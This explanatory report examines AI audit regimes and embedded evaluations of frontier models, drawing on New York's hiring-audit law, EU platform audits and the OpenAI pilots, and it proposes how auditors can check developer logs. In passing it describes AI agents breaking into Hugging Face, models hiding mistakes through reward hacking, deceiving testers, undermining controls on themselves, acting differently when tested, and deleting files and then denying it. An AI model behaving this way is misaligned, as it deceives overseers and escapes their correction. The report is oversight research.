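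In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If the example above also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

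They could do this only because the law requires auditors to publish the number of unknown applicants. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues more generally that regulators can check only what is in the audit report.

The New York law's measure would have been too narrow even with complete data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered and 49.8 percent of those hired. An audit like those New York requires would have found no significant disparity. The paper followed applicants through each stage and found five, including a ratio of 0.758 in shortlisting for full-time jobs. The Center for Democracy and Technology also thinks the New York law was too narrow to change much of what employers do.

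The city has also enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published a review of the first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from researchers' lists of companies that had published an audit. The check therefore missed every employer that had posted nothing.

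The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. That is a serious gap, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision. Enforcement may still become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

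### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The first 19 providers published theirs at the end of 2024. Unlike Heron's auditor, DSA auditors have a right of access to all relevant data from the platform, including data about algorithms. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY reported that the company had not limited the audit procedures.

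The auditors made little use of this access. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found few signs of ambitious testing in the reports. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the platform's algorithms, and the auditors of TikTok and LinkedIn made similar statements. Yet the algorithms that choose what users see are a main source of the risks the DSA addresses. The EU's audit rules require tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts, so an auditor who asks few questions can avoid testing.

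The auditors also let the companies define the criteria. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. EY copied the law's wording into its Facebook report and added management's definition of "frequently", which starts at seven violations in a year. EY's contract excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. This resembles PwC's assessments of Facebook, even though the DSA auditors had a statute to apply.

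*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares how the auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked the same obligations. One of these bans showing ads based on profiling to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Facebook and Instagram's auditors accepted whatever age a user stated, so a 12-year-old who typed 19 counted as an adult. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed that the company sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure or method.

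TikTok's auditors admitted they lacked the evidence to tell whether its recommendation controls had worked throughout the period. They gave TikTok a negative conclusion where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. This gives auditors a reason not to disclose gaps in their evidence. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

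They also cite an experiment that shows why a platform's own explanations of its algorithm need checking. Researchers set up TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok still gave "You commented on similar videos" as the explanation for 34 percent of the videos it showed those accounts.

In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting gave X the only negative opinions on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It noted, among other things, that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but had not produced it. Albert recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X ignored FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on many obligations that the European Commission is already investigating, and it followed that advice in its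 audit of X. Four other platforms had received no opinion on their systemic risk duties in the first round under the same approach.

X may have had other reasons for the change, but it could have predicted BDO's silence from the group's published position. The practice also leaves the public without an auditor's view where the regulator already suspects a problem.

### When the duty should start

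Marlow can judge whether its chatbot is likely to create a high risk because it knows what the chatbot is for and whose posts it will use. Heron's maker cannot list Heron's uses, because one company develops such a model, many others adapt it, and its possible outputs are almost limitless (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, 2024). If the duty depended on intended use, Heron's maker could call it a general assistant and stay outside the law, much as New York employers can decide that their software only advises.

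A better equivalent is the amount of computing used in training, which AI laws already use. The company can count it, and few companies reach the threshold, so the regulator can keep a list and notice who has not reported. But computing power measures the size of the training run rather than the danger. A smaller model trained on Heron's outputs might be nearly as good at hacking. The regulator would therefore need the power to add a smaller model to the list when a test result or an incident justifies it.

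Starting at release is also too late, because a thief could steal the weights during training, and internal use carries its own risks. An AI law could require an assessment before a large training run, as data protection law does before processing, and updates before internal use and before release. The first assessment, like Marlow's, would mostly contain forecasts, but it could still state who will have access to the weights and which test results would make the company stop.

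### What the company should assess

Most of the required contents of a privacy assessment have an obvious equivalent for an AI model. Heron's maker can describe the model, list the risks and set out its safeguards. Unlike Marlow, it can also provide test results, because the model exists by the time of release. The law can therefore demand those results where a privacy assessment has only ratings of likelihood. The company should have to list every relevant test it ran, with the settings and the score, including tests with unfavorable results.

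The necessity test is much harder to apply to AI models. Spain's regulator could fault Aena's face recognition because the airport operator had less intrusive ways to check passengers. Nobody can say whether Heron is necessary for a task that its maker has not specified. The nearest substitute is to compare ways of releasing it, such as with or without internet access, or to everyone or only to vetted customers. This comparison is a weaker test because the company would supply most of the evidence about the benefits of each option.

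Mökander and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing separate audits of the developer, the model and each application built on it. A hospital that uses Heron to summarise patient records knows what it is using the model for and can assess the effects on patients, if Heron's developer gives it the necessary information. But the hospital can't find out whether Heron would help someone attack another hospital, so the developer has to be accountable for that risk.

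Privacy audits and AI audits also differ in their criteria. A privacy auditor can ask whether Marlow has a legal ground for using the posts, but no law limits how many hacking tasks out of 100 a model may complete, and specialists have not settled how to run the test. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The DSA auditors had legal criteria and still let Facebook define the important words. Even New York's simple formula caused confusion. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one higher ratio in 54 percent of the audits.

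Someone other than the company, most obviously the regulator, therefore has to turn each claim into a criterion before testing starts. The regulator will sometimes make a criterion too strict or too lenient, and developers have an incentive to train their models to pass a fixed test. Criteria that expire after a year would limit both problems. The experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed were somewhat less confident about limits set by outsiders than about audits, with agreement between 51 and 78 percent.

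### Who should check, and on what evidence

Prior consultation under the GDPR depends on the company's own risk rating, which rewards companies that underrate their risks. A law for AI models could instead require consultation for every new model above the threshold. This would be unworkable for privacy assessments because there are far too many of them, but only a handful of developers train models this large.

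The main objection is that automatic consultation comes close to a licence. It would delay useful products, and a regulator without enough expertise might officially approve a dangerous model. Timing is also a problem, because prior consultation under the GDPR can take months, while outside evaluators of AI models have sometimes had only days. Developers would have to plan their releases differently to leave time for any serious audit.

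The British "approved person" procedure is the best starting point for the audit itself, since the regulator decides what the report covers and can reject the auditor the company nominates. X's change of auditor is a good argument for letting the regulator choose the auditor instead. But the procedure is slow and few firms can test a model like Heron, so the regulator would have to line up auditors before it needed them.

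The rule that findings must not rest mainly on managers' assertions would carry over unchanged, but it isn't enough by itself, because the random scores in New York were not assertions by management. EU rules require DSA audit evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but Solarova and colleagues found that this left auditors wide discretion. Cen and Alur note that Local Law 144 leaves the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to get access to the algorithm. An AI law should require the auditor to draw the sample, rerun the most important tests on the version intended for release, and report every request the company refused. These steps would add cost and some security risk.

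Fines need to be large. New York's maximum of $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year for one violation, which Heron's maker takes in every 14 minutes or so. A GDPR-style fine of 2 percent of annual turnover would be $400 million. Even a fine that large would come too late if the company had already published the model's weights, because it could not take them back.

Fines can also discourage testing. Wright and colleagues point out that a New York employer may prefer not to know whether its software discriminates, because an audit could supply evidence for a lawsuit. If Heron's maker faced a fine for a bad test score, it would have a reason to test less. The law should instead punish late notices, missing tests and false statements, and respond to a bad score by delaying the release.

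### From notice to decision in 49 days

Suppose a law put these parts together for Heron. (The design and its numbers are invented.) Day 0 is a Monday.

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer | Reports the planned training run and files a first assessment |
| During training | Regulator | Picks an auditor from a list it has already vetted; the developer will pay |
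| 0 | Developer | Gives notice of release, with the updated assessment, a list of all tests and a frozen copy of the model |
| 2 | Regulator | Confirms that the file is complete; if it is not, the clock returns to day 0 |
| 4 | Regulator | Orders an audit and sets the criteria, or clears a minor update without one |
| 7–32 | Auditor | Tests the model and samples the records for 20 working days |
| 37 | Auditor | Sends a draft to the developer and the regulator |
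| 39 | Developer | Returns corrections of fact, which the regulator also sees |
| 42 | Auditor | Delivers the final report |
| 49 | Regulator | Allows the release, attaches conditions or blocks it, and publishes its reasons |

In its notice, Heron's maker repeats its claim about hacking and cites the score of 6 tasks out of 100. Its list of tests also includes the run with more attempts and better tools, in which Heron completed 30. On day 4 the regulator sets the criterion at fewer than 10 tasks out of 100, with the tools and attempts that a real attacker would have. The auditor reruns the 100 tasks under those conditions, and Heron completes 31. It completes 12 of 40 new tasks that the developer has never seen, a similar rate of 30 percent. The claim fails because both rates are above the regulator's limit.

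On day 49 the regulator blocks the release. The developer then adds a filter against hacking requests and now claims that attackers who try to get around it will complete fewer than 10 tasks. The auditor spends ten working days on that claim and reports on day 63, and the regulator decides on day 70. An honest developer could have saved three weeks by making the second claim at the start.

Developers rarely go seven weeks without changing a model. If Heron's maker retrains it after day 7, the auditor repeats a quarter of the tests, and if the scores clearly change, the count of days returns to day 7. The count also pauses whenever the developer owes the auditor evidence, so that delay hurts the developer more than anyone else.

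The clearance for minor updates is the obvious loophole, because the regulator would rely on the developer's own comparison with the older model. The regulator could audit one in five of these updates at random. A developer that mislabelled four major models as minor updates would then have a 59 percent chance of at least one audit.

If the regulator misses its deadline, it can extend the deadline once by 14 days. After that, the developer may release the model, but the regulator must announce that it has not approved the model. This rule favours the developer, but the opposite rule would let an understaffed regulator block a model by doing nothing, which legislators would probably find harder to accept.

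Internal use needs a compromise too. From day 4, staff could use Heron for ordinary work if the company logged everything and gave the auditor access to the logs. They could not use it on the company's security systems or to train other models until the regulator had decided. Developers would probably resist this rule more than any other, because it would slow their research.

The number of staff needed looks manageable. If six developers each gave four notices a year that led to a full audit, and every audit took six people seven weeks, the audits would take 1,008 person-weeks a year, or about 23 full-time staff. The UK's privacy regulator has more than a thousand. Paying 23 people would be much easier than finding 23 who can test a frontier model and who neither work for its developer nor hope to work there.

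## Appointing the auditor and agreeing the terms

No American or European law designates an auditor for Heron, so the developer and the auditor have to agree in a contract who selects the auditor, who pays, who approves the individual staff, who decides on requests for access, who may redact the report and who receives the full version. Any of these terms can bias the result even if everyone is honest.

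### Who selects the auditor

Suppose five firms could audit Heron. In past reports, two have usually accepted a developer's own test settings, while three have insisted on more attempts and better tools. Heron completes 6 hacking tasks under its developer's settings and 30 with the extra attempts and better tools, so the developer's choice of firm largely determines the result.

Readers can't tell from a single report whether a company chose its auditor in the hope of a favourable opinion, unless the company names the firms it approached, explains its choice and discloses any auditor it dropped in recent years. EU law makes large platforms publish an audit report every year, so readers could see that X changed auditors after a negative opinion. When a developer commissions one voluntary audit of one model, readers have no series of reports to compare.

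### An experiment on who chooses and who pays

The best evidence on selection and pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court there had imposed outside pollution audits on industrial plants, which chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial. Some plants stayed under the old system. For the others, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by an organisation that supported the study, the trial changed three things:

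- a random draw decided which auditor went to which plant
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- inspectors went back to the plants and rechecked a random sample of the auditors' work

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was usually higher. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false pass. In January 2015 Gujarat's pollution regulator issued a revised audit scheme with random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts.

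The trial introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the 80 percent came from each. Random assignment stops a lenient report from helping an auditor win next year's contract, and a fixed fee stops a plant from paying more for a better result. But neither gives an auditor a reason to climb the chimney and take a real reading, because the fee is the same for an invented one. The rechecks do, so they are probably the most important part to keep in any copy of the scheme.

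### Whether the result carries over to AI

The incentives look much the same as in a pollution audit. Heron's maker chooses and pays the auditor, and both know which side of the limit the maker wants to be on. But AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that make these reforms alone unlikely to produce a similar improvement.

An inspector in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and compare a new reading with a legal limit, but a second AI test result can be harder to interpret. If a second evaluator gets Heron to complete 14 hacking tasks where the first reported 8, the first may have cheated or may have allowed fewer attempts. Rechecking an AI audit therefore requires a frozen copy of the model and a full record of the settings. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only three groups can test Heron and one of them employs people who recently left Heron's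 developer, only two are suitable for random assignment.

The biggest difference is that an auditor at a chimney can measure the smoke directly, whereas Heron's auditor sees only what the developer makes available. The Gujarat reforms made auditors independent of the companies they audited, but they would not stop a developer from picking the forty transcripts that a randomly chosen auditor receives.

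The trial is still a strong reason to distrust audits that a company both arranges and pays for. It also suggests a simple way to check published AI audits: look for scores that bunch just below a limit. If the limit is 10 tasks out of 100 and the audits of six developers all report 8 or 9, somebody should repeat the tests. The explanation could be innocent, since a developer may have strengthened its safeguards only until the model passed.

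### A common fund to pay auditors

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose something close to Gujarat's central pool. The leading AI companies would pay perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and set eligibility rules. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

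The money looks sufficient, since even at the lowest rate six developers would contribute about $60 million, or $2.6 million for each of the 23 full-time testers that the invented 49-day procedure would need. The plan also deals with ties that a ban on result-dependent fees would miss, such as an assessor's shares in the developer or hope of working there. Without such a fund, groups that refuse developers' money depend largely on philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie call unpredictable and insufficient.

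The proposal is weaker on control. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the industry's Frontier Model Forum should convene the founding members and provide the first money, so the companies under assessment would help to design the scheme. Contributions would also be voluntary, and a company could stop paying after a harsh report. A law that made contributions compulsory would solve that problem, but it would not give assessors access to the companies. The proposal says that assessors must have sufficient access but gives the fund no power to obtain it. The fund could at least publicly name any company that turned away an assessor or refused a request. It could also spend a tenth of its budget on repeating other assessors' tests, which would bring it closer to what worked in Gujarat.

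### Staff and access requests

A developer has good reasons to vet an auditor's staff. Anyone who will handle a version of Heron that refuses nothing should pass a security check. But the right to approve staff also lets the developer exclude the one person on the team who knows where to look, such as a former employee who resigned over safety. The developer could truthfully call that person's history a conflict of interest. The audit report should therefore state how many people the auditor proposed, how many the developer rejected and on what grounds.

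Of all the terms, control over access requests probably gives the developer the most influence. If Heron's developer approves 18 of 20 requests but refuses the two that matter, the auditor's findings can all be accurate and still leave out what matters. Delay can have the same effect. In a six-week audit, a log that arrives after four weeks leaves the auditor only two weeks to read it. A dated list of requests and responses would reveal both refusals and delays, provided the contract lets the auditor publish it.

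### Redactions and trade secrets

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

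The companies' worry about know-how reaching rivals is more serious with embedded teams. In four months inside a developer, a team may learn which training methods work and which expensive experiments failed, and its members will still remember this after signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so a leak could cost their shareholders a great deal.

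Reuters describes two precautions under discussion. One would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems proportionate, although it would shrink an already small pool. The other would have company employees observe the embedded teams. This is more damaging, because an engineer who would speak frankly to an evaluator alone will be careful with a colleague listening.

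Neither precaution settles what to do when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Suppose Heron's auditor finds that the company rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it hid its mistakes, and that hidden mistakes rose from 2 to 9 percent of runs during training. The company could fairly redact how the reward works, since a competitor might copy it, but redacting the increase in hidden mistakes would protect its reputation rather than a trade secret.

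A reader of the redacted version cannot tell which of these happened. The auditor could publish the length of each redaction, the company's reason for it and the conclusion that the missing passage supports. Someone who works for neither the auditor nor the company could then read both versions and confirm that the public one does not mislead.

Redactions also do less harm when someone who can act on the full report receives it. If it goes only to Heron's managers, they can ignore it. A regulator or board committee can demand changes, although the FTC received PwC's warning about phone makers in 2013 and Facebook still replaced the control with an easier one. The report should name everyone who received the full text, and the recipients should publish what they did in response.

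### What Transluce agreed with OpenAI

OpenAI publicly promised embedded evaluation after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from embedded work, but its argument is sound, because a test just before release comes after months of internal use. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

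*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games its scoring). Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, read the models' raw reasoning, and run some of their own tests. They will also see selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

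Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. But the two sides plan a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not finalised the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating access for it while writing its report on the pilot.

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is the most valuable clause in the agreement because, if Transluce asks to see 30 internal tests and gets 12, readers will know that it did not see the other 18.

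Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded team learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions had a meaningful effect on its conclusions. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then, if necessary, to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

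The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Suppose Transluce finds that released models deceive the people testing them in 1 percent of runs and an internal model does so in 12 percent. Its public report could include only the lower figure, and readers would be reassured.

The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce calls it an independent oversight committee, but critics of OpenAI doubt that the Foundation's board is separate enough from the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. Any other director on the committee therefore also has duties to the business. Such a committee can still press managers about a bad finding, and it is a better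 recipient than the managers alone. But the public cannot know whether the committee does so unless it publishes a response.

### The other three agreements

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the terms of the other pilots at length. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

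Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though they will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which seems right. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives a hospital little assurance. Mowshowitz also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money shows some independence, but a possible buyer is still an awkward client for an assessor, and readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

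METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The work covers only that run, but METR sets its own priorities and can sample saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, and the logs of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Sampling lets it estimate how often misaligned behaviour occurred in the run. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of the monitoring systems.

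Apollo Research's brief is the most ambitious. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has framed the work as four claims to check:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
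- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

Apollo plans two public reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for material to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", meaning here the company's own confirmation. If Apollo cannot verify an engineer's candid remark, it can therefore publish it only as an assertion by management. The rule has some justification, since an engineer may be wrong or may be repeating gossip. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is much better than saying nothing.

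Apollo's team also cannot talk freely to everyone at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on a pre-approved list. An employee who suspects that managers buried a test result would need courage to use that route. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

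### Apollo's complaint about its scope

In early December, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

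OpenAI denied the charge. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its head of research, Mark Chen, calling Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging in its memo that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

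The two companies' statements do not quite contradict each other. Meinke was talking about the full scope and Chen about the initial access, so OpenAI may have meant to widen access later. OpenAI's announcement was vague because it offered "selected" models and saved versions and "relevant" training data for the first stage. A schedule naming the models, dates and types of record would have been much clearer.

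If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could comment on the first of the four claims, but only for that part of that model's training. It could not comment on whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because training records do not cover what happened afterwards. Apollo would have to report most of its brief as a scope limitation, a restriction that stops an auditor from examining something the conclusion depends on.

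The episode also tested Apollo's right to describe its working conditions. Outsiders learned of the disagreement within weeks, while the parties could still fix it. That is an advantage over the Facebook assessments, whose one known warning stayed secret for years. But Apollo had to publicly criticise the company that decides on its access, and OpenAI, in its reply, treated the criticism as a pressure tactic. An assessor with less standing might have kept quiet. The agreements could spare assessors the choice between public criticism and silence by sending disputes over scope to someone both sides have accepted in advance, who would have to decide within a few days.

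### Anthropic's programme and a common standard

Anthropic also chooses who carries out its reviews. The "employee-like access" it has announced for METR goes further on paper than anything in OpenAI's pilots. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Access alone does not guarantee that, because Anthropic can still pick a different evaluator next year. METR is in a stronger position than most evaluators, since it works with both companies and would be hard to replace. A strict rule against working at two developers at once would weaken that position, unless the rule applied to individual staff so that METR could keep a separate team at each company.

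Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Readers can judge access and resources from a report that describes the evaluators' working conditions, but they also need to be able to compare reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out minimum conditions for evaluators' work, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If every embedded team did the same, a hospital comparing two models could see how many requests for access each developer had refused.

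OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it would share what it learns to help establish good practice. Evaluators have a reason to agree on minimum conditions without waiting for developers. A developer can replace one group that insists on such conditions with a more accommodating one, but it would find it hard to replace every group if it needs an outside evaluator before the end of the year.

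## Testing the data a developer supplies

An auditor with good contract terms still receives most of the evidence from the developer. Before relying on it, the auditor has to find out whether the records are complete, whether the scores are correct, and whether both describe the model the developer will release.

Data can mislead on all of these points even if everyone at the company is honest. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own tests of safety benchmarks and found that software details that don't show in the reported numbers could by themselves produce an audit's conclusion. They studied only two models and five benchmarks, but because of this risk, an auditor should run the checks below even at a company it trusts.

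| What goes wrong | How it happens without bad faith | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts are a selection | A script discards runs that crashed | Matches the records against an independent log, then draws the sample |
| The score is the best of several | Staff rerun a test that seemed broken | Fixes the test plan in advance and counts every run |
| The test was too weak | Staff ran out of time after one attempt per task | Repeats it with more attempts and better tools |
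| The model saw the questions in training | Text collected from the web included a published test | Uses tasks that the developer has never seen |
| The tested model is not the released one | Engineers compress the model to save money | Compares file fingerprints and answers |
| The model behaves differently when tested | The model picks up cues that nobody intended | Compares tests with records of ordinary use |

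### How financial auditors treat a client's own figures

Financial auditors also work mostly from the client's records. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information the company produced should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. Asking staff is not enough by itself to show that a control works. The standard also treats evidence as more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly or from a knowledgeable source outside the company.

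A financial auditor can check what a customer owes the client by writing to the customer. The PCAOB makes the auditor responsible for choosing which items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies, which keeps the client out of the exchange.

A newer rule covers electronic documents from outside sources that the client passes to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The auditor should find out how the client received and stored the document, and then test either whether the client changed it or the relevant controls. The rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows auditors to skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable. The IAASB, which writes international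 audit standards, has also proposed stricter requirements for judging the reliability of evidence. Its proposal, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026), is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

Heron's auditor can copy most of this, but two parts work poorly for AI audits. A financial auditor can write to banks and customers, but an AI auditor may have few outside sources because the developer often owns the machines, the test software and the logs. A cloud provider's bill may be the closest equivalent to a bank statement. Testing the controls instead of the data is also risky when nobody has agreed what good controls look like, as Facebook's privacy assessments showed.

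### Missing transcripts

Suppose Heron's developer has run 10,000 tests, and in 100 of the transcripts Heron deletes a file and then denies it. An auditor who draws 500 transcripts at random would find about five of these on average. The chance of finding none is about 0.6 percent.

But the developer's software may discard any run that ends in a crash, and 95 of the 100 faulty runs may have crashed because Heron deleted something it needed. The auditor then receives 9,905 transcripts, only five of them faulty, and a sample of 500, as before, includes none of the five about 77 percent of the time.

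A bigger sample would not correct this. An auditor who read all 9,905 transcripts would find five faults and report a rate of 0.05 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent. AS 1105 states the general principle that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

To discover that 95 transcripts are missing, the auditor needs a count from somewhere else:

1. The auditor obtains a list of test runs from a record that another team or company keeps for its own purposes, such as the cloud provider's bill or the log of the system that allocates computing time.
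2. The auditor matches the list against the transcripts in both directions. A run on the list without a transcript is missing, and a transcript without a run on the list has no known origin.
3. The developer produces or explains whatever does not match.
4. The auditor records a fingerprint of the complete set. A fingerprint, which specialists call a hash, is a short code computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a different code.
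5. The auditor draws the sample with its own random numbers.

Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, requires auditors to select samples so that every item in the population has a chance of selection. A transcript discarded before the sample is drawn has no such chance. An auditor may also want to choose some transcripts deliberately, such as the longest runs or those that touched a password file. This is a good way to find faults, but under AS 1105 the auditor cannot project the results to the remaining transcripts. The report should therefore present them separately from the results of the random sample.

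### Who wrote the log

Matching two records is a useful check only if one of them comes from a source other than the developer's test software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) inspected sixteen harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent, operate tools for it and record what happened. None of them kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

The researchers then altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered copies. One AI model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered records but also 42 percent of the unaltered ones, so its flags were weak evidence that a record had been altered. A panel of people did worse than any of the models, flagging 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the unaltered ones. Careful reading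 is evidently a poor way to check whether a transcript is genuine.

Keeping a second log worked much better. The researchers' test environment logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and kept this log outside the harness. In a trial whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

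The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording the reply or the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. An auditor who read those transcripts would have seen no sign that replies were missing.

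Digital signatures do not fill such gaps. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that an outsider who holds a log's fingerprint can detect a later deletion, but not an event that nobody recorded. The paper proposes holding back each action until the system has safely stored a record of it. Heron's developer could do the same by setting up its test system to start each run only after an entry reaches a log that the auditor holds. *Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests sending records to several independent logs, so that one dishonest log could not hide an entry without the help of all the others.

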